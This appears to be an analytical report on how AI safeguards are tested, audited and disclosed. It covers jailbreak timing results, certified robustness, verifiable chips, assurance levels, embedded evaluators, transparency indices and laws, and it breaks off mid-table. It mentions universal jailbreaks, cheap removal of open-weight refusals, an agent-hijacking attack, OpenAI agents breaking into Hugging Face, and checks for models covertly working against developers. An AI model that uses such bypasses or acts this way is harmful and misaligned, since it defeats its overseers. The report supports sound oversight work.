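The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, and it has found one for every system it has tested. Of two models released six months apart, the first took 10 minutes, because the tester could use a vulnerability that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack, and the Institute thinks a novice would need far longer. Both tests were about biological misuse, where safeguards are strongest. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk, reports 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

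On the smartcard scale, increasing the time an attack takes from 10 minutes to 7 hours earns one extra point, while restricting a document the attack needs earns 2. The better safeguard would gain more than one point overall, because the need to invent a new attack would also raise the expertise score. Even so, a scheme that copied the scale unchanged could give more points for classing a document as Restricted than for a fortyfold increase in the attacker's working time.

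The Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources companies put into building and testing them. It found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack. It did not compare companies by how much they publish, so its figures can't show whether the companies with better-protected systems were also more secretive.

Secrecy protects open-weight models least, because anyone can download them. Attackers can inspect the whole model and make unlimited attempts, and the developer can't fix copies already in circulation. According to the Institute, basic techniques cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and users can switch off separate monitoring. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. One possible safeguard that doesn't depend on secrecy is removing harmful material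 from the training data. Early evidence suggests this can stop a model from learning dangerous skills, though the Institute considers its practical effectiveness unclear.

Government testers have also attacked commercial safeguards with inside information. CyberScoop reported that between May and August 2025 OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it gave the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, several early versions of its classifiers before release. OpenAI describes its arrangements with these bodies as voluntary in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

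The UK AI Security Institute credits its results partly to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. NIST, which includes CAISI, says the work led to concrete security improvements at both companies. Researchers also found an attack that took over another user's OpenAI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) in half of attempts.

These tests support controlled disclosure, because they led to repairs without the companies telling the public how their safeguards worked. They don't measure how much that information helps an attacker. To measure that, a second team of similar skill would have to attack the same safeguard without the information. If the uninformed team needed 40 hours and the informed team needed 30, an evaluator would have a measured basis for crediting secrecy, at least until the information leaked.

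### Guarantees that don't depend on secrecy

Some AI defences come with a mathematical proof of what they resist. Researchers call this proof a certificate, but it is unrelated to the certificates that laboratories and certification bodies issue. Each proof covers one input and shows that no change to that input smaller than a stated distance can alter the classifier's decision.

One common method, randomized smoothing, works as follows for an image:

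1. The system makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to each. The noise has strength σ.
2. It classifies every copy and takes the most common label as its decision.
3. From the counts it calculates a cautious lower limit, p₁, for the probability of the most common label, and an upper limit, p₂, for the probability of the runner-up.
4. The guaranteed distance is r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

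If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, then r = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. An attacker who changes the image by less than 0.64 can't change the label unless the sampling in step 3 was misleading, which is unlikely.

The formula doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. The proof covers every change within the distance, including the one that an attacker with the weights, the training data and the source code would choose. Publishing those details can't shorten the distance, so an assessor could give an open design full credit for it.

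Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these guarantees still fall well short of security. A certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that gave every input the same label would have a certificate for each one but be useless. An input that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate, which then shows that the wrong answer is stable.

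The guarantee also covers only certain kinds of change. A slight rotation that a person would hardly notice may move an image much further than 0.64 by the mathematical measure. The problem is worse for text, because someone can reword a whole request without changing its meaning. The usual certificates do not cover stolen models or hidden weaknesses planted during training. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guaranteed" will persuade companies to drop other protections.

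Certificates can even help attackers, because the distances rule out smaller changes and so narrow the search for one that works. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Like making refusals look alike, this restricts what the system reveals in use but still lets the developer publish the method.

### Chips that rivals have to inspect

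Chips that enforce rules on AI development face stronger attackers than a chatbot's classifier does. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews chips that could report how much computing a project used, prove their location, or stop working without a valid licence. These mechanisms may have to withstand attackers as capable as states. Such an attacker may own thousands of the chips and can take some apart unobserved.

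Under Petrie and Aarne's proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), rivals must be able to inspect the design. Only the cryptographic keys and the AI developer's own data and models stay secret, so the proposal closely follows the open design principle.

Making a safety mechanism easier to audit can make it easier to disable and slower to deploy. Building the monitoring processor deep into an AI chip would make it harder to disable but harder for outsiders to audit. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it separate blocks on the chip that the manufacturer could make open source. Even then, they estimate that chips with built-in monitoring would take about four to eight years to displace older ones in leading AI projects. Updating the firmware (low-level software) on existing chips would be much quicker, but auditors would find firmware harder to check on a proprietary chip than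 on a dedicated processor.

Keeping secret the rule that separates permitted work from forbidden work would make a forbidden training run harder to disguise, but a state could still learn how to get past it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses using flexHEG devices to classify what chips are doing, and assumes that well-resourced adversaries may try to disguise that work. A state that didn't know what the device checks for could run as many disguised jobs as it liked and note which ones the device allowed. It could also use spies or take the device apart.

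Keeping the rule secret, even successfully, would defeat its purpose, because the parties couldn't check that it treated their projects fairly or reported only what the agreement allowed. A published rule will have loopholes that states can look for. The flexHEG design addresses this with updates that take effect only when enough of the agreed parties approve them. These updates can change the rules in software but not the physical enclosure around them.

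The enclosure is the weaker part. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), physical defences are much less suited to formal proof, and existing tamper-proofing may not be good enough for high-stakes agreements. How strong the tamper-proofing must be depends on the purpose. Verifying what chips have already done only requires that nobody can tamper with large numbers of them unnoticed, since large violations need many chips. Guaranteeing what chips will do in future also requires the enclosure to disable the chip before an attacker gets in.

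Hiding where the tamper sensors are might delay the first attack, although this didn't protect TROPIC01, and rivals would have to accept a part they couldn't inspect. Inspectors could achieve similar surprise by choosing at random which devices to open. The parties could publish that procedure in full, because the only secret is the next choice, which changes every time.

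## Telling the assessor without telling the public

Rival states may insist on inspecting a chip themselves, but most people who use an AI model will never examine its safeguards and have to trust an assessor who has. Controlled disclosure gives the assessor the implementation details without giving them to attackers. A company can then keep its design secret and still earn a rating that deserves confidence, provided the assessor sees enough and outsiders have good reason to believe the assessor's report.

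### Why the assessor's access matters

A tester who fails to break a safeguard may have missed a serious weakness. A tester who knows the design is less likely to miss one, so that tester's failure is stronger evidence that the safeguard works.

Suppose an assessor has 200 classifiers to test, and half of them have a serious weakness. A tester who knows the design finds the weakness in 80% of the flawed classifiers. An equally skilled tester who doesn't know it finds the weakness in 30% of them. Neither reports a weakness that isn't there.

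| Tester | Weak classifiers caught | Weak classifiers that pass | Sound classifiers that pass | Chance that a classifier that passed is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the design | 80 | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Does not know it | 30 | 70 | 100 | 41% |

Before any testing, each classifier had a 50% chance of being weak. An uninformed tester's failure to break it lowers that chance only to 41%, while an informed tester's failure lowers it to 17%. Both testers could have attacked the same classifier, so the gap reflects a difference in confidence rather than in the classifier's resistance. Five uninformed testers would have to fail independently to give more confidence than one informed tester's failure.

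A successful attack is stronger evidence of present danger when the tester hasn't seen the design, because an outside attacker could probably do the same. A safeguard that only an informed tester can break may still stop outsiders until the design leaks.

The 80% detection rate in this example is optimistic. Laboratories with confidential access missed EUCLEAK in about 80 evaluations. If an informed tester finds a weakness only 10% of the time, a classifier that passes still has a 47% chance of being weak, so the assessor has learned almost nothing from the test. Repeating the test helps little if every laboratory looks in the same places.

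More access to an AI model makes it easier for assessors to detect problems. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who can only send requests and read replies cannot cover the enormous range of possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which techniques the tester tries. Such testing has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors. A tester who can also switch off the classifiers can tell whether a model failed to give a dangerous answer because it lacked the knowledge or because a classifier blocked it. More access can also prevent false alarms, since testers can rerun tests and have more context for the results.

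Access is less useful to assessors when they have little time to use it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

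### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits of AI companies by AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Access accumulates from one level to the next.

| Level | What the auditor gets | A conclusion this could support | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system. The auditor can query several versions, turn safety classifiers on and off, and read an overview of the safeguards | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
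| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the models' internals. The auditor can remove and examine every safeguard, read internal safety documents and interview staff | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its rules for this release | Problems in systems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any system or decision | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size has taken place | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware suppliers |
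| AAL-4, very high | Permanent verification by several independent teams, with tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and destructive tests of sample hardware | The company kept to the agreed restrictions, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. The difference matters for safeguards because a company can change a filter's threshold after the audit or run a different filter for some customers.

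Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Their cost estimates, which they call highly uncertain, are $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels.

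The information the public receives changes much less from level to level. Every audit report should give its scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the assurance level, and the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full report, while outsiders get a redacted or summarised version. At AAL-3, an oversight body also receives the unredacted report and can inspect the audit itself. More people can therefore check the auditor at a higher level, but the public doesn't necessarily see more of the evidence.

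The assurance levels depend on the auditor's access, and on the time and independence needed to use it, rather than on how well the safeguards resist attack. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a company that advertised "AAL-3" without the auditor's conclusion would tell its customers very little about safety.

A developer that published its classifier's design would keep its assurance level, because the auditor would still see the same things. A developer that hid the design from the auditor could lose its level. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion if the developer has no good reason for refusing. The levels therefore neither penalize publication, as the smartcard method does, nor reward it.

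AAL-4 is a partial exception, because it requires open-source tools for recording where models and logs came from. Brundage and colleagues envision AAL-4 being used for purposes such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. As with the proposed chips, parties that distrust each other need verification tools they can both inspect.

They also want every audit to list the assumptions its conclusions depend on, and to lapse when one of them fails. If an auditor judged a classifier strong enough only while its training data stayed secret, that secrecy would belong on the list. The company would then have to report any leak it knew about.

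### How much detail the assessor needs

An assurance level sets the overall depth of an audit. Charnock and colleagues consider the narrower question of how much a developer tells an outside evaluator about its safety mechanisms, and describe three tiers of disclosure.

| Tier | What the evaluator receives | Risk if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | A list of the safeguards in use, such as filters, refusal training, protection against tampering and staged release; the types of incident the company tracks; known vulnerabilities | Low, because the tier holds back most of what would help someone bypass the safeguards |
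| Substantial | How the filters, monitors and refusals are built; thresholds; error rates and other performance figures; methods for keeping a model's written reasoning faithful to how it reached its answer | Higher, because the tier gives roughly equal weight to assurance and to limiting exposure |
| Comprehensive | Direct access to the classifiers, including their weights; the data used for refusal training, including hostile prompts; internal protections such as limits on employees' access | Highest, because precise details could help adversaries develop more effective attacks |

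The minimal tier gives an evaluator an overview of the company's approach, and the substantial tier shows where coverage has gaps. Only the comprehensive tier lets the evaluator work on the classifier directly, which is roughly what the informed tester in the earlier example needed. Charnock and colleagues suggest minimal information for a small update to an existing model and comprehensive information when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

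The tiers don't sort details perfectly by danger. Charnock and colleagues mention filter thresholds in both of the upper tiers, which matters little because a company can change a threshold quickly. They also put known vulnerabilities in the tier meant to carry the least risk, which is more of a problem. A list of general categories may be harmless, but a description of an unrepaired flaw would help an attacker more than the filter's architecture would. A company could give the categories to every evaluator and share working attacks only with the few who need to reproduce them.

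### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to show

Outside assessors were already seeing more confidential material before the latest promises. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind.

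In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and promised to let outside researchers work inside the companies as embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

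On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of the three, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this.

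Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describe the terms of METR's access at Anthropic. Zvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes much of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
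| Access | Company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information OpenAI withholds because sharing it is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to intellectual property |
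| Talking to staff | Staff can share what they would share with a colleague working on the same risks, apart from the categories above | Apollo can talk to pre-approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
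| Disputed redactions | METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

METR's access at Anthropic seems to lie between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Its tools and conversations go beyond a typical AAL-2 audit, but it doesn't have full access to the models because it isn't allowed to see their architecture. This restriction could also affect tests of safeguards. For instance, to judge how the probes in Anthropic's newer classifiers could fail, an evaluator might need to know something about the model those probes read.

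Anthropic does not offer every evaluator these terms. Reuters describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

OpenAI's other three agreements are narrow too. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He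 welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise, and notes that none of them involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

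Staff also have to feel free to talk to assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Such fear would reduce what an assessor learns, whatever the reason for the dismissals and even if the written terms were generous.

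OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. They may show whether the company would notice a misbehaving model, but they will provide little evidence of how long an outside attacker would need to get past the filters on its public products. Someone would still have to attack those filters to rate their resistance, as the UK AI Security Institute does.

### When the assessor leaks

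A leak from an assessor could do as much harm as publication, but without the outside scrutiny that publication attracts. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry what they learn from one to another. Even limited access can reveal more than the company intended. For instance, an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out parts of its architecture.

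Telling an assessor a secret raises the risk of a leak by a larger proportion when fewer people already know it. Suppose 100 employees know a classifier's details, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 9.5%. Adding six equally careful assessors raises it to about 10.1%. But if only three employees knew the secret, the same six assessors would triple the risk, from 0.3% to 0.9%. Controlled disclosure therefore adds proportionally the least risk for details that many employees need anyway, and the most for the few secrets a company guards most closely.

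Most of the proposed safeguards come from other industries. They include confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, records of which files an evaluator opened, and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", people who may see the other side's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Assessors also have their own rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material kept separate even within the organisation.

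Technical methods could reduce the need for trust. In a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, an evaluator can test a model without copying it or showing the company the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a more recent pilot in which Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts. This is useful because a company that knew the prompts could prepare its model for them.

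Some measures against leaks make the assessment less independent. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having employees observe embedded teams as they work. Brundage and colleagues instead want test environments in which the company can neither watch nor influence the tests. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two of them at once. This would limit the spread of secrets, but it would also reduce the already small supply of available experts and make each one more dependent on a single company.

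Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can probably manage the risk of leaks. That seems reasonable for filter architectures and performance figures, which become less useful once the company rebuilds the filter. Weights and hostile prompts need more protection, and giving assessors on-site access looks safer than giving them copies.

### Who pays and chooses the auditor

AI companies choose their evaluators, as the developers of certified products do, and may not invite back an evaluator who embarrasses them. Brundage and colleagues accept that banning fees tied to results is not enough, because auditors may still believe that future work or access depends on favourable findings.

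Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says in its update that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but a business partner can have a large financial interest in that company without owning shares.

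Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and disclose their financial ties. They also propose that auditing firms avoid depending on one client. Other professions typically begin to worry when a client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If all its clients paid the same, a firm would need at least seven to stay within a 15% limit, or ten to stay within a 10% limit. There are few leading AI companies, so an auditing firm might have to find other kinds of client or work under a looser limit.

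Changing who pays would do more. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company has to pay, and Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards such arrangements by the end of 2026. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. The nonprofits wouldn't rely on the company for fees, but it would still decide which of them got access. A public body that assigned auditors and could withdraw their accreditation would address both problems. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with similar powers, modelled on the board that oversees auditors of American public companies, although they don't say it should assign auditors to clients. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits, so their support for auditing deserves the same caution as a company's praise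 for its auditors.

### A report the public cannot check

A reader of a redacted report can't repeat the tests or see what the company removed. The best available remedy is to let the assessor comment on the removals. METR saw the unredacted version of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and judged that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) promised a new review if changes to the public version materially affected its opinion.

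The remedy has limits, even with the same assessor and company, because a report with no redactions can still rest on evidence that readers have to take on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which contained no specific redactions for METR to judge. That part relied substantially on internal tests and surveys that the public could not see, and METR did not review whether leaving them out was appropriate.

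Companies can also shape a report without removing its conclusions. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises Reuters reporting, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public data, though the researchers said the main conclusions were unchanged. Apollo can't include a finding in a report if it comes only from conversations with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, but readers won't learn what it was.

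Other safeguards let someone else check the work on the public's behalf. Auditors could register their questions and success criteria before testing, so that they can't adjust them to fit the results. They could also record their methods in enough detail for another auditor to repeat them, and give an oversight body the full report. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. But regulators assign those examiners, whereas Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and decides what they may see.

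Controlled disclosure reduces the conflict between scrutiny and secrecy but doesn't remove it. It works best for readers who already trust the assessor, while a sceptic has to decide whether the assessor was competent and free to report. It also doesn't expose the safeguard to the wide range of outside attackers that publication can attract. An assessor who has studied the whole design must still decide whether to grade the safeguard against an attacker who also knows the design.

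### What laws and the White House accord require

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by CNBC, but gives no clear instructions for carrying out the reviews, according to RBC-Ukraine. Companies and assessors therefore have to settle access and confidentiality by contract, and two companies could meet the pledge with very different audits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. More than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for auditors against retaliation.

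In 2025, the California bill AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state, and another bill, SB 813, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers or their models. Enrolment would make it easier to identify auditors and report misconduct, but it would not by itself give auditors access to a company's files.

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory for some developers. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, applies to companies that develop the most capable AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2028, they must commission independent compliance audits. MINT reports that they will also have to publish summaries of these audits. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, endorsed the bill. However, the companies still commission the audits themselves, and the public doesn't get the evidence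 behind the summaries. A compliance audit also checks whether a company did what it was supposed to do, not how well its filters resist attack.

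## Indices and laws that reward or require publication

A developer can lose points under the smartcard rules by publishing a design, but two indices of AI companies reward publication. One gives points only for disclosure, while the other grades how responsibly companies behave but relies mostly on what they publish. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York expect developers of the most capable models to publish some of their safety practices, but let them withhold certain details.

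### Points for telling the public

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship AI models. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company has disclosed a particular fact in enough detail and none otherwise. Two members of the team scored every indicator separately and agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions. The companies could then correct the scores and disclose more, which raised their totals by almost ten points on average.

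Five of the indicators cover safety measures in the model itself and the protection of its weights.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Companies that earned it, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| List of measures | Naming the safety measures added after the model's main training | 8 |
| Link to risks | Saying which risk each measure addresses | 5 |
| Effectiveness | Testing how much the measures help and publishing the result | 3 |
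| Reproducibility | Publishing the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the test | 0 |
| Theft prevention | Describing how the company stops people copying or leaking the weights | 8 |

Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI each earned four of these points, while Alibaba, Meta, Midjourney and xAI earned none. On average, companies earned 37% of the points in the table and 75% of the points on five other indicators, which cover protections in the products that they and their customers build on a model.

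A company can earn most of these points without disclosing anything that would help an attacker much. Wan and colleagues acknowledge the worry that describing security measures could undermine them, but think companies can meet the theft-prevention point with little or no loss of security. They note that Anthropic and Google, which cite security when they withhold other facts, both disclosed enough to earn that point. The reproducibility point is harder to defend on security grounds because the prompts in a safeguard test may include attacks that work. A company could therefore have a good reason to give them only to assessors.

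A developer can earn points by publishing a weak mechanism. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse harmful requests using a few dozen examples, and a simple jailbreak gets past the training 90% of the time. The company names the training, says which risk it addresses, and publishes that figure with the code and prompts used to measure it. It would earn four of the five points, as many as Anthropic, including one that no company has yet earned. A competitor with a classifier that takes experts weeks to defeat would earn nothing if it published nothing about it.

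This isn't a fault in an index presented as a measure of transparency alone. Customers of the first company know that its safeguard hardly works, while the competitor's customers know less about theirs. The score misleads people who read it as a resistance rating.

A developer can also lose points for withholding a detail, even for a good reason. The index generally gives the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about the contract, so a company could improve its score by signing a confidentiality agreement. It also gives the point if the company doesn't have the information and names the firm that does. Wan and colleagues describe no similar exception for security. If they applied these rules to the TROPIC01 chip, Tropic Square could get credit for the parts its suppliers won't let it describe, but not for the detector positions it keeps secret to slow attackers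 down.

Every point also counts the same, however useful the disclosure is to the public or to an attacker. Releasing a model's weights earns one point, and so does publishing a log of changes to the model. Developers that release weights score higher on average, but they can still disclose almost nothing about how they limit misuse. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model but earned only one of the ten points for safety measures in models and products.

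### Whether the points change what companies do

There is some evidence that the index has led companies to publish more. Earlier research found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their models' weights had published nothing about doing so by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues found more disclosure a year later, and attribute the increase to new disclosures that the index prompted some companies to make.

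According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall is because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and the index team made several others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also dropped, from 74% to 30%. The team prepared reports for six important companies that didn't submit their own, and these scored about half as much on average as the reports that companies wrote themselves. That is partly because companies can disclose facts that outsiders can't find, and partly because more secretive companies are less likely to write a report.

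IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build products with it. The five scored companies that belong to an industry safety group, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all finished in the middle. The team thinks these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, points in an index do little to offset points in a certificate, because a manufacturer may need the certificate to sell its product at all.

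### Safety grades that depend on published evidence

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to measure safety itself. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in six areas, with no fixed weights for the 37 indicators. The overall grade is the average of the six area grades. The table leaves out the grades for risk assessment, existential safety, and governance and accountability.

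| Company | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | F | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

Several indicators concern safety mechanisms. "Current harms" includes the model's results on public safety tests, its watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI-generated content), and whether the company stops customers from removing safeguards through further training. "Safety frameworks" covers the risk-reduction measures a company commits to. For "existential safety", the experts look at how the company monitors and controls its models during internal use. They also consider bug bounties (rewards for reporting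 flaws) and whether outsiders tested the model before release.

A weak mechanism is less likely to earn credit here than in the transparency index. The safety tests measure how the model behaves, and the experts can decide that a published plan isn't good enough. For example, the institute lists Anthropic's classifiers among the industry's constructive efforts on existential safety, but the experts judged these efforts "entirely inadequate", and no company scored higher than D+ in that area.

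Withholding information can hurt a company more under the Future of Life Institute's grading, because missing evidence affects the safety grades as well as the grade for information sharing. The institute says that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell whether a company that discloses little also does little. It doesn't try to assess how well companies protect their models' weights, because they rarely publish enough for that, whereas the transparency index can award a point for theft prevention because it requires only a description of the measures. The institute also can't check individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true, so a company that exaggerates the strength of a classifier could get a better grade than one that keeps a stronger classifier secret.

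The institute also surveys the companies to fill gaps in the public record, and one of its ten indicators for information sharing is whether they answer. It publishes the answers, so companies can't use the survey to disclose a safeguard's details in confidence. Mistral didn't answer and came last. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, it told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models. Users can download and modify Mistral's models, so the company has little control over their safeguards, but that is also a reason for reviewers to worry about them.

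The direct reward for openness is fairly small. Information sharing makes up a sixth of the overall score, so improving by a full letter grade in that area adds about 0.17 points on a scale where a C is 2 and a B is 3. That is less than the 0.27 points by which OpenAI leads Google DeepMind. The disclosures that the Future of Life Institute recommends, such as measurable limits on risk, who can stop a release, and whistleblowing policies, would give attackers little help. A company could follow most of this advice and still keep its classifier's architecture and training data secret.

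### What developers must publish and what they may leave out

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but otherwise requires little public disclosure, according to Wan and colleagues. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers safety measures in more detail. By December 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index had signed all of the Code, and xAI had signed part.

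California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. New York's legislature passed the act in June 2025 and later agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The table shows the original New York version because its redaction rules differ more from the others.

| Rule | What the developer publishes | What it may withhold | Who else can see the full text |
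|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of its safety framework and its reports on each model, where assessing or reducing large-scale risks requires this | Details that would undermine safety or security measures, and "sensitive commercial information" | The EU's AI Office receives it |
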